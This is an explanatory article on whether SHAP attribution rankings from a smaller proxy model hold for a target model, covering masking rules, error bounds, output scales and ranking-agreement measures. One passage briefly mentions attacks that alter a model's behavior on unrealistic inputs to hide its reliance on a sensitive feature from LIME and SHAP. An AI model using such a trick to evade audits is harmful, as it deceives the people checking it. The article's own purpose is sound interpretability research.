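# Whether SHAP rankings computed on a smaller proxy model hold for the target model

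## What a proxy SHAP ranking is and why researchers use one

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits one prediction of a machine-learning model into contributions from the parts of its input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, taking the arithmetic from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a joint payoff among players. If a language model classifies a film review as positive, SHAP gives each word a number for its contribution to that prediction. Sorting the words by that number produces an attribution ranking.

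SHAP requires many runs of the model on altered copies of the input. Researchers who cannot pay for those runs on the model they want to explain (the *target model*), or who lack the access they need, sometimes calculate SHAP values on a different, usually smaller model (the *proxy model*). They then treat the resulting ranking, called a *proxy SHAP ranking*, as if it came from the target model.

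### Masking and the value function

A *feature* is any part of the input the researcher chooses to score, such as a column in a table, a patch of an image, a word, a sentence, or a whole worked example in a prompt. To *mask* a feature is to remove it and run the model again. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so the researcher needs a rule for what to put in its place. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found more than a dozen such rules across 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing*, including zeros, grey pixels, blurring, and random draws from the dataset. For text, the simplest rule is to delete the word.

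Once the rule for filling in removed features is fixed, the *value function* v(S) is the number the model returns when only the features in the set S remain, for instance the probability of the label "positive". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice of rule as often the most consequential one in the calculation. One common rule uses values from the whole dataset. Another uses only values that fit the features still present. The two rules give the same value function only when the features are independent of each other, which real features seldom are.

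Comparing the SHAP rankings of a target and a proxy makes sense only if both models use the same features, masking rule and output. For language models, this is a reason to score words or sentences instead of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), since two models may split the same text into different tokens.

### Two words, four masked inputs

Take the review "not bad" and a classifier that returns the probability of "positive". Two words give four masked inputs, counting the empty one and the complete one. The probabilities here are invented:

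| Words left in | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

To calculate SHAP values, we start from the empty input and add one word at a time. If "not" is added first, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40, a contribution of −0.10, and "bad" then adds 0.30. If "bad" is added first, it contributes −0.40, and "not" then adds 0.60. A word's SHAP value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". These values sum to 0.20, the difference between the probability for the full input (0.70) and the empty input (0.50).

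For d features the same average is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two words it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is the only additive attribution method with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every context, its attribution does not fall.

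Exact SHAP values require running the model on every masked version of the input, and the number of versions doubles with each feature. Twenty words already need about a million runs, which is about where Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit.

### Kernel SHAP, LIME and leave-one-out

Kernel SHAP, from the same 2017 paper, avoids the full count. It runs the model on a sample of masks and fits a linear equation to the outputs, with one coefficient per feature. The coefficients estimate the SHAP values because of how the fit weights each mask. A mask that keeps k of d features gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d,k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d,k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of d. For ten words, a mask that keeps one word gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The empty and full inputs get infinite weight, which in practice means that the equation must match the model's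 outputs on them exactly.

The regression returns the exact SHAP values when it includes every mask, but with only a sample of masks it returns an estimate that varies slightly from run to run. Lundberg and Lee repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size on two small decision trees. Kernel SHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer model runs than the older method of sampling feature orders, but its estimates still varied. Two features with nearly equal values can therefore swap ranks between two runs on the same model, even when no proxy is used.

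LIME, introduced a year before SHAP in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also masks parts of the input, queries the model and fits a weighted linear equation. However, it gives masked inputs less weight the further they are from the original, and its equation keeps only a limited number of features. Suppose that in the "not bad" example the full input has weight 1, each one-word input ½ and the empty input ¼. The fitted coefficients are then about +0.37 for "not" and +0.07 for "bad", so "bad" has the opposite sign from its SHAP value even though the model and its four outputs are the same.

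A *leave-one-out score*, which is simpler still, is the output on the full input minus the output with one feature removed. It gives +0.60 for "not" and +0.30 for "bad", which add up to 0.90, far more than the actual change of 0.20. The scores can also add up to less than the actual change. Lundberg and Lee used a toy sickness score that equals 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, removing either symptom raises the score, so each symptom has a leave-one-out score of −3 but a SHAP value of +1. Evidence that leave-one-out rankings agree across models therefore does not necessarily apply to SHAP rankings.

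### One input or a whole dataset

The explanations so far each concern a single prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) follows the usual convention of calling such explanations local and explanations of a model's general behavior global. To get a global ranking from SHAP, researchers commonly compute the values for every input in a dataset, average the absolute values for each feature, and sort the features by that average. Taking absolute values keeps a feature that contributes +0.3 on half the inputs and −0.3 on the other half from averaging to zero, but the resulting ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

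Averaging SHAP values across rows is straightforward for tables, because a feature such as "age" is the same column in every row. Free text has no columns, and the fifth word of one review is unrelated to the fifth word of another, so the researcher has to average over something that recurs, such as a vocabulary word or a fixed slot in a prompt template. The term "global Shapley scores" can also refer to the output of SAGE, a related method, but SAGE scores measure how much each feature lowers the model's loss over a dataset, not the mean size of its SHAP values.

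Global rankings can look very different from rankings for a single case because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature can matter a great deal globally and hardly at all in a particular case, or the reverse.

### Closed models and the bill

Kernel SHAP needs only a model's outputs, so in principle it works on a model whose internals are secret. But closed weights rule out the faster approximations, such as Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP, which pass signals or gradients through the network. Researchers therefore have to query the model repeatedly, which costs money.

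*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes proxy models as a cheaper way to compute explanations. Its example is a user who wants to cut superfluous examples from a prompt to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. One explanation takes about 1,000 queries, so checking the idea on 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries and costs over $100, possibly more than the shorter prompt would ever save. The paper lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, at $0.07, roughly a thirty-sixth of the price. Models of that size also run on a single consumer graphics card. These were the prices at the time, but an explanation takes about 1,000 queries at any price.

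However, researchers can avoid a proxy by using an attribution method that needs few queries to the target model. Leave-one-out takes 41 queries for a prompt of 40 sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant of LIME that needs five or ten queries per unit of text, or 200 to 400 for the same prompt. Avoiding a proxy is harder for researchers who want SHAP values specifically or have thousands of inputs to explain.

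### Turning an answer into a number

SHAP also needs v(S) to be a number, but a target model that writes a summary returns a paragraph. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term *scalarizer* for a function that converts the text into a number.

If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to produce it from each masked input. The score is the average log-probability over the answer's ℓ tokens:

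score(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x).

Here x is the masked input and yₜ is the t-th token of the original answer. Many commercial interfaces return only text, which makes this calculation impossible. An interface that lists the few most likely tokens may not be enough either, because masking can make the original answer so improbable that its tokens drop off the list. An open proxy provides the probability of every token, which attracts some researchers more than the price does.

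The text-only alternative is to have the model generate a new answer to each masked input and measure how similar that answer is to the original one. Liu and colleagues do this for short factual answers. They use a small auxiliary model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Other scalarizers match the two texts token by token, or use a second model to check whether one text implies the other.

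These scores are not interchangeable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same outputs of the same model using six such scores, then compared the resulting attributions by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. In a summarization test, the five text-based scores correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.95, but with the log-probability score at only 0.43 to 0.58. In a question-answering test with another model, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.89 among the text-based scores and 0.44 to 0.47 with the log-probability score.

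If a researcher ranks a proxy's inputs using log-probability and a closed target's inputs using text similarity, they could expect the rankings to correlate at around one half even if the two models were identical. The rankings also explain different things if the target and proxy write different answers and each is scored on its own. Scoring the proxy on the target's answer avoids this second problem.

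### A proxy is not a fitted surrogate

Strictly, a *fitted surrogate* is a simple model trained on the target's own outputs to imitate it, though the literature sometimes also uses "surrogate" for small stand-in models. The linear models inside LIME and Kernel SHAP are fitted surrogates. Covert and colleagues also describe larger ones, which are neural networks trained to reproduce the original model's predictions when parts of the input are missing.

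Unlike a fitted surrogate, a proxy model is not trained to imitate the target. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, learned from its own data rather than from GPT-4o's responses to reviews with words deleted, so any similarity between the two models on masked inputs has to be tested. Researchers can measure a surrogate's error on the data used to fit it, but they can't measure a proxy's error until someone queries the target.

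When researchers compute a SHAP ranking on a proxy, Kernel SHAP fits a linear equation as a surrogate for the proxy, and the proxy stands in for the target. Even an excellent fit between the equation and the proxy is no evidence that the proxy matches the target.

### Which claim is supposed to carry over

"The proxy's ranking holds for the target" can mean several things. Suppose two classifiers read "slow but funny, moving film", both start from 0.50 on the empty input, and their SHAP values come out as follows (again invented):

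| Word | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| funny | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| moving | +0.18 | +0.25 |
| slow | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| film | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| but | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The two models make the same prediction with nearly the same probability, 0.88 and 0.90. The proxy's top two words are the same as the target's but in reverse order, so the proxy gives the wrong word as the most important. Its full ranking by absolute size is wrong in two places. Its SHAP values have the right sign for four words and the wrong sign for "film", whose value is close to zero in both models.

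What researchers need from a proxy's SHAP values depends on the task. Naming the word that drove a decision requires the top feature, while a shortlist for closer inspection requires only the top few. Researchers who shorten a prompt by deleting the least useful examples one at a time rely on the bottom of the ranking, where the values are small and examples easily swap places. Finding examples that push the model towards wrong answers requires the sign of each value.

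A proxy can match the target's global ranking even when its local rankings, those for individual predictions, are wrong. For example, suppose the target scores two loan applicants, and the absolute SHAP values for age and income are 0.3 and 0.1 for the first applicant and 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. The proxy gives 0.1 and 0.2 for the first and 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. Both models average 0.20 for age and 0.15 for income, so their global rankings match, but the proxy's top feature is wrong for both applicants.

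## When two models must give the same ranking, and when they need not

The weights in the SHAP formula depend only on the number of features, so if two models share the same features and masking rule, any difference between their SHAP values must come from differences in their outputs. We can therefore calculate how much the outputs can differ before two features might swap places in the ranking.

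### The proxy's error is itself a SHAP value

Lloyd Shapley derived his 1953 formula from a few axioms. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives three: the players' values add up to the total payoff, relabelling the players only relabels their values, and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's values in each. Mathematicians call the rule about sums *linearity*. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023), a paper on valuing training data, states it for any two value functions f and g and any coefficients a and b:

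φᵢ(a·f + b·g) = a·φᵢ(f) + b·φᵢ(g).

Let f be the target's value function and g the proxy's. Setting a = 1 and b = −1 gives

φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g) = φᵢ(f − g).

So the proxy's error on a word is that word's SHAP value in the function f − g, which is the disagreement between the two models on each masked input. (A researcher who can estimate this function's SHAP values can use them to correct the proxy.)

Adding a constant to the value function leaves Shapley values unchanged, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes, so a proxy whose output is 0.2 too low on every masked input still gives the right SHAP values. Multiplying the value function by a positive number changes the values but not their order, as Wang and Jia (2022) point out for rankings of training data in *Data Banzhaf*. For example, if a proxy always returns 0.3 plus half the target's probability,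 its outputs can be far from the target's and each of its SHAP values is half the right size, but its ranking is exactly right. A negative multiplier reverses the signed order but keeps the order by absolute size. This happens when a researcher scores the probability of "positive" on one model and of "negative" on the other.

The consistency property from Lundberg and Lee also compares two models, but it constrains one feature's value at a time and doesn't guarantee the same ranking. Suppose each word contributes the same amount in every context within each model, and words A and B have SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.20 in one model and 0.35 and 0.60 in another. A's value rises, as consistency requires, but A drops from first place to second. The uniqueness theorem, which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves in detail, doesn't guarantee the same ranking either,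 because it allows two models to have different explanations.

### How close the outputs have to be

The order of two features depends on the gap between their SHAP values. A lemma in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives that gap directly:

φᵢ − φⱼ = 1/(d − 1) · Σ [ 1 / C(d − 2, |S|) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. Each term compares the output when i joins the words in S with the output when j joins them instead. S can have any of d − 1 sizes, from 0 to d − 2. The C(d − 2, |S|) sets of one size share a weight of 1/(d − 1), so all the weights together sum to 1, and the gap is a weighted average of these comparisons.

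Suppose the target and the proxy differ by at most e on every masked input. Each comparison involves two outputs, so it differs between the models by at most 2e, and so does an average of such comparisons. **If the gap between two features is larger than 2e in one model, the other model must put them in the same signed order.** A researcher who knows e can therefore apply this test to the gap in the proxy without computing the target's SHAP values.

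In the invented review "slow but funny, moving film", the gap between "funny" and "moving" went from +0.06 in the target to −0.05 in the proxy. That is a change of 0.11, so the models must differ by at least 0.055 on some masked version of the review, even though they differ by only 0.02 on the full review and agree exactly on the empty one.

For rankings by absolute size, the threshold is higher. A single SHAP value is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), so it can also move by up to 2e between models. One feature's absolute value might shrink by 2e while the other's grows by 2e, so a gap of more than 4e is enough to fix the order. This threshold is safe but not the smallest possible. For instance, if both features have positive SHAP values in both models, their order by absolute size is the same as their signed order, and a threshold of 2e is enough.

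Shifting the proxy's output or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so the researcher can also adjust for these differences before measuring e. This means replacing g with a·g + b, with a positive a and any b that bring the proxy closest to the target. The new e is the difference that remains, and the gap to compare with 2e is a times the gap in the original proxy.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a related bound for whole explanations. If two models' outputs differ by at most e, the Euclidean distance between their lists of d SHAP values is at most 2√d · e. The proof contains the 2e limit on a single value, but the theorem limits the overall change in the values (8.9e for twenty words) and doesn't cover their order. The same bound holds for leave-one-out scores. Lin and colleagues infer from it that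 an accurate distilled or quantized copy of a model (a smaller network trained to imitate it, or the same network stored at lower precision) should have similar attributions. There is no such reason to expect a small e for an independently trained proxy.

### Which masked inputs decide the order

The pairwise formula uses only masked inputs that contain exactly one of the two words. The proxy's errors on inputs with both words or neither don't affect the signed order. The full input contains every word, so checking that the proxy matches the target's prediction and confidence on it provides no direct evidence about the signed order of any pair.

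The inputs that do count have very unequal weights. With ten words, the output on a single word has a weight of 1/9 in the comparison, as does the output on all but one of the words. The output on a particular set of five words has a weight of only 1/630. An isolated error of 0.1 therefore changes the gap by 0.011 on a one-word input, but by less than 0.0002 on a five-word input. So the proxy's behavior on nearly empty inputs matters a great deal, even though the researcher probably has little interest in one-word reviews.

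*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) found the same sensitivity in rankings of training data, where the "players" are training examples and the value function is a trained model's performance. Shapley rankings were especially unstable when the experimenters changed how they handled very small sets of examples. Rankings by the Banzhaf value, which puts less weight on small sets than the Shapley value does, were much more stable under the same change.

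Leave-one-out rankings depend on even fewer inputs, because the order of two words depends only on two outputs, one with each word removed. Wang and Jia calculated the smallest disturbance that could reverse the order of a pair, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors over all sets. They considered pairs that the value function separates by at least some fixed amount at every set size. By their formula, a Shapley ranking of ten words can withstand a disturbance about 5.8 times as large as a leave-one-out ranking can. A few bad outputs are therefore less likely to change a SHAP ranking, but that advantage shrinks if the proxy makes the same mistake on many masked inputs.

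### Equal predictions guarantee nothing

Consider two classifiers that read a text with three words, A, B and C. Each letter equals 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked, and the value functions are

f = 0.55 + 0.30A + 0.05B + 0.05C

g = 0.55 + 0.05A + 0.30B + 0.05C.

| Words left in | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 |
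| A, B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A, C | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| B, C | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both models predict "positive" on all eight inputs, and on four of them, including the full text, they return the same probability. Because each word adds the same amount in every context, its SHAP value is its coefficient. The top-ranked word is A for f and B for g. Comparing only predicted labels could not distinguish the two models, even across every possible mask.

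The example also shows that 2e is the best possible threshold for signed order. The largest difference between the models is 0.25, and the gap between A and B goes from +0.25 to −0.25, a change of exactly 2e.

Even models that give the same probabilities on real data can rank features differently. Lin and colleagues built two logistic models on four features, with coefficients 5, 0, 3, 1 and 0, 5, 3, 1. The first two features were identical in their dataset, so the models gave the same output on every realistic input, although one relied on the first feature and the other on the second. When they masked features with a fixed value or with random draws from the whole dataset, they created inputs on which the two features no longer matched, and the models' SHAP values could differ widely. When they drew replacements that fit the remaining features, the two features still matched and the difference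 was close to zero. The advantage of this method shrank as they made the two features less correlated.

Lin and colleagues link this to known attacks on LIME and SHAP, in which someone alters a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on a sensitive feature. A proxy can unintentionally differ from its target in the same way, because training on real text does little to make two models agree on text that nobody writes.

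### Probability or log-odds

Researchers also have to choose the scale of the output. Many classifiers calculate *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then convert them to a probability p. The conversion preserves which of two outputs is higher, but it is nonlinear, so it can change a SHAP ranking even for a single model.

Take a model whose log-odds are 1 + 2A − 1.9B + 3C, and compute its SHAP values on both scales:

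| Word | SHAP value in log-odds | SHAP value in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | +0.184 |
| B | −1.9 | −0.201 |
| C | +3.0 | +0.269 |

Ranked by absolute size, A is above B in log-odds but below it in probability, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The empty input already has a probability of 0.73, so adding A alone raises it only to 0.95, whereas adding B alone lowers it to 0.29. If C is present, the probability is 0.98 before A is added, so A makes almost no difference.

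The signed order in this example is C, A, B on both scales, as it must be when the log-odds are a simple sum. In such a sum, a word with a larger coefficient gives a higher output than a word with a smaller one in every context. Any conversion that preserves which output is higher keeps every comparison in the pairwise formula positive, so the signed order stays the same.

When words interact, even the signed order can change between probability and log-odds. Suppose word i alone gives a probability of 0.50 and word j alone gives 0.60, but adding a third word to each raises these to 0.97 and 0.90. In probability, j averages 0.015 higher. In log-odds, i averages about 0.44 higher, because the step from 0.90 to 0.97 is much larger on that scale than the step from 0.50 to 0.60.

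Published examples show the same effect. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) plotted one model's attributions in log-odds and in probability, and found that the order of the important features differed. But its probability attributions were rescaled from the log-odds ones, so the comparison is less direct than computing SHAP separately on each scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derived the formulas for a simple model with additive log-odds. In that model, a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature when computed in log-odds, but also on all the other features when computed in probability.

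The choice of scale matters for proxies because a smaller model may be less confident than its target. Suppose the model in the table is the target, and the proxy's log-odds are exactly half the target's on every masked input. The proxy's SHAP values in log-odds are then also half the target's, so the rankings are identical. In probability, the proxy's SHAP values are +0.166 for A and −0.154 for B, so the proxy ranks A above B by absolute size, while the target ranks B above A. Comparing the models in log-odds removes this error, but it magnifies disagreements between probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are 2.3 apart in log-odds.

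If the masking rule averages over several random replacements, the researcher must also decide whether to average before or after converting between log-odds and probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4, which average 2. Averaging the corresponding probabilities instead gives 0.74, or log-odds of 1.05. The target and the proxy must also use the same order.

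### Why the guarantee is hard to use

The main problem with the 2e rule is finding e. It has to cover every masked input (about a million for twenty words), and checking them all would take as many target queries as computing exact SHAP values, which would make the proxy pointless. A random sample needs fewer queries but gives only a lower limit on e, since the worst disagreement may be on an input outside the sample. The average disagreement on the sample doesn't give e either, because it summarizes typical errors rather than the largest one.

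Knowing how well the models agree on ordinary text doesn't solve this. Lin and colleagues derived a bound on the difference between two models that agree closely on one region of inputs, such as realistic ones, when some masked inputs fall outside it. If two classifiers agree within 0.02 on realistic text and 30% of the filled-in inputs are realistic, the bound is 0.02 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7, or about 1.41. This is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. When words are deleted instead of filled in, each mask produces only one input, often a fragment such as "but moving". If that input falls outside the region, the bound gives no information about it.

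Close ties are the other obstacle. Wang and Jia point out that if a value function barely separates two players, a tiny disturbance can swap their ranks. Close ties are hard to avoid in long inputs. Suppose twenty words all have SHAP values of zero or more and together raise the probability from 0 to 1. If neighbors in the ranking are at least δ apart, the values must be at least 0, δ, 2δ and so on up to 19δ, which add up to 190δ. Since the values total 1, δ can't exceed 0.0053, and guaranteeing the full ranking would require the two models to agree within about 0.0026 on all million inputs. A clear top word is much easier to guarantee. If it has +0.40 and the next has +0.10, it stays first as long as the models differ by less than 0.15 on every input.

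A researcher comparing only one pair does not need e and can estimate the target's gap from the pairwise formula. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) uses this difference directly to compare two data owners, because computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard (at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution). When the pair is two words, each sampled comparison takes two queries to the target.

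The proxy's ranking can be right even if it fails the 2e test. The test allows for the worst case, in which every error pushes the same pair in the same direction, and Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases. With ten words, independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 would typically change a gap by about 0.012, while errors of 0.05 that all push the same way would change it by 0.10. Real errors probably fall in between. A proxy that gives "funny" too much weight is likely to do so in many of the masked inputs that contain the word, and averaging over more of them won't remove the error.

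## How agreement between two rankings is measured

Researchers can rarely prove that a proxy's ranking is right, so they usually test it by computing SHAP values on both models for a sample of inputs and comparing the results. The same two rankings can score perfectly on one measure of agreement and poorly on another, so researchers have to choose a measure that fits the claim they are making.

A common set of six measures comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They asked 25 data scientists what counts as disagreement between two explanations. Twenty-one said explanations disagree when their top features differ, 19 when features have opposite signs, and 18 when the top features are in a different order. Sixteen also looked at the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned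 these answers into formulas for comparing different explanation methods on one model, but the formulas work just as well for comparing one method on two models.

### Scores for one review

Here is the invented review "slow but funny, moving film" again, with the words ranked by absolute SHAP value:

| Word | Target's value | Target's rank | Proxy's value | Proxy's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | +0.24 | 1 | +0.20 | 2 |
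| moving | +0.18 | 2 | +0.25 | 1 |
| slow | −0.08 | 3 | −0.06 | 3 |
| film | +0.03 | 4 | −0.01 | 5 |
| but | +0.01 | 5 | +0.02 | 4 |

*Top-K overlap* is the Jaccard coefficient of the two top-K lists, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two rankings swap their first two features, agree on the third and differ on the fourth, the overlap is 0 for K = 1, 1 for K = 2 or 3, and 3/5 for K = 4. The *feature agreement* of Krishna and colleagues divides the number of shared features by K instead, which gives 3/4 for K = 4. For a single input, a feature agreement of F equals an overlap of F / (2 − F), but this conversion isn't exact for averages over many inputs.

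*Rank agreement* counts only shared features that have the same position in both lists. For K = 3 it is 1/3, because only "slow" is in the same place. *Sign agreement* counts shared features that have the same sign in both lists, and is 4/5 over all five words. For smaller K it can be low even if every shared word has the same sign. With K = 4 it is 3/4, although the signs match for all three shared words, because each list has one word that the other lacks.

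Two other measures use the whole ranking. Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / [n(n² − 1)],

where D is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Four words are each one place off, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Eight of the ten pairs match, so τ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both measures treat all neighboring swaps alike. Swapping "funny" and "moving" costs no more than swapping "film" and "but", although only the first swap changes the top word.

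*Average precision* treats the target's top K features as the correct answers. It is the mean of the shares of correct features in the proxy's ranking, measured from the top down to each correct answer. With K = 4, the proxy's first three words are correct, the fourth ("but") is not, and the fifth ("film") is, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5)/4 = 0.95.

| Claim about the proxy | Measure | Score here |
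|---|---|---|
| It finds the most important word | Top-1 overlap | 0 |
| It finds the three most important words | Top-3 overlap | 1 |
| It puts the top three in the right places | Rank agreement, K = 3 | 0.33 |
| It shows which way each word pushes | Sign agreement, all words | 0.80 |
| It gives roughly the right order overall | Spearman's ρ | 0.80 |
| It orders most pairs correctly | Kendall's τ | 0.60 |
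| Its list starts with the target's top four words | Average precision | 0.95 |

Researchers sometimes calculate average precision against the sentences a person marked as relevant instead of against the target model's ranking. Two models can then have equal scores without agreeing. If a person marks sentences A and B, the rankings A, C, B and B, C, A both score 0.83, but they have different top sentences.

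### What random rankings score

Suppose two models rank 25 words at random. There are 2,300 possible top-three lists for the second model. Of these, 1,540 share no word with the first model's list, 693 share one, 66 share two, and 1 shares all three. The corresponding overlaps are 0, 1/5, 1/2 and 1, so the expected overlap is

(693 × 0.2 + 66 × 0.5 + 1) / 2,300 ≈ 0.075.

The same calculation gives a chance overlap of about 0.16 for the top 3 of 12 words and about 0.03 for the top 10 of 196 image patches. An average overlap of 0.16 is twice the chance level for 25-word texts but no better than chance for 12-word texts.

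In the five-word review, random rankings have an expected top-four overlap of 0.68. The measured 0.6 is the lowest possible value, because two lists of four words out of five must share at least three. The average precision of 0.95 is only 0.09 above the random average of 0.86. Random rankings have an expected ρ and τ of 0, but short inputs often get high scores by chance. About one in 15 random orders of five words has a ρ of 0.8 or more.

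Chance levels also affect how to read published results. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features in a criminal-justice dataset and found somewhat higher scores for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement (the share of pairs in the same order) than for their other measures. Random rankings would also score higher on those two measures, averaging 0.71 and 0.50 respectively, compared with 0.14 on rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. On news text they used the top 11 words, about a quarter of the average length, so chance feature agreement was about 0.25. A score of 0.61 between two gradient-based methods was therefore much stronger evidence of agreement than it would have been on the criminal-justice data.

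The *consistency index* adjusts overlap for chance. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) gives it as (r·d − K²) / [K(d − K)] for two lists of K features out of d that share r of them. It is 0 when the lists share as many features as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. Two top-three lists with one word in common have an overlap of 0.2 for any text length, but their consistency index is 0.24 for 25 words and 0.11 for 12. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared seven measures on all 16,384 pairs of feature sets drawn from seven features, and the only measure without a correction for chance differed strongly from all the others.

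### The noise ceiling

Kernel SHAP's estimates vary from run to run, so even identical models can produce different rankings. The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement a researcher could measure given the estimation error in both rankings. For Pearson correlation, which compares the SHAP values themselves instead of their ranks, Charles Spearman's attenuation formula from 1904 shows the effect of this error:

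measured correlation = true correlation × √(target's reliability × proxy's reliability).

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in estimated SHAP values across features that comes from real differences between the features rather than estimation error. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the two models' reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the measured correlation is about 0.67, and even a perfect proxy would have a measured correlation of only about 0.75.

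To estimate reliability, a researcher can run Kernel SHAP twice on the same model, with new random masks each time, and correlate the results. Alternatively, the researcher can split the masks from one run into two halves and fit each half separately. Each half gives noisier estimates than the full set, so the researcher applies the Spearman–Brown correction, which changes the correlation r between the halves to 2r / (1 + r). *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes this split-half procedure for brain recordings, with the result averaged over many random splits.

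Averaging more runs per model raises the highest correlation that can be measured between the two rankings. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives the reliability of an average of m runs as mR / [1 + (m − 1)R], where R is the reliability of one run. Averaging four runs per model would raise the reliabilities in the example from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.94 and 0.90, and the measured correlation from 0.67 to 0.83. If an input has few enough features to compute exact SHAP values on one model, that model's reliability is 1, and only noise in the other model's SHAP values lowers the measured correlation.

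The ceiling also depends on what counts as noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) estimates that disagreement among human raters limits the correlation between a model's predictions and the average rating to about 0.82. Counting variation between retrained copies of the model as noise too lowers the ceiling to between 0.74 and 0.78. A researcher explaining one particular target model should not count this variation as noise, because a retrained copy is a different model.

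Dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation, but the estimate can be badly wrong when reliability is low. Li and Ni applied this correction to two measures of training-image difficulty within each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a true correlation. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their confidence ranges. Each of their classes had about 500 images, whereas a review may have only 25 words, so reliability is even harder to estimate for a review.

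The attenuation formula also assumes that the errors in the two sets of SHAP values are independent. They may not be if the researcher uses the same random masks for both models, since an unlucky sample may push both sets of estimates in the same direction and inflate the correlation. A researcher applying the formula should therefore draw separate masks for each model. Shared masks are still useful for estimating the difference between the models' SHAP values, because the common errors partly cancel.

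The formula is exact for Pearson correlation under its assumptions, but generally only approximate for rank correlations. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, derived conditions under which noise pulls Kendall's τ towards zero, but found no comparably simple conditions for Spearman's ρ. In a simulation with normally distributed data and a true ρ of about 0.485, noise with half the variance of the true values reduced ρ by about a third, as the Pearson formula predicts. Schulman found that the formula also holds unchanged under one model of ordinal measurements. It may fit SHAP values for text less well if a few words have large values and the rest are near zero. Noise then reorders the low-ranked words and lowers ρ, while the top three stay the same.

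Top-K overlap has no such formula. A practical substitute is to run the target twice with different masks and calculate the overlap between the two runs. If the top three features from each run overlap at only 0.6, a proxy with similar noise can't be expected to do better.

### Agreement that comes from the explanation method

Two models' rankings can also agree more than random rankings would even if the models don't rely on the same words. Suppose 12 of the 25 words in a text are content words and the other 13 are words like "the" and "of". If both rankings put all the content words first but each orders them at random, the expected top-three overlap is 0.16 instead of 0.075. This may happen because the models treat the two kinds of word differently, but the explanation method can also favor certain words or positions regardless of the model.

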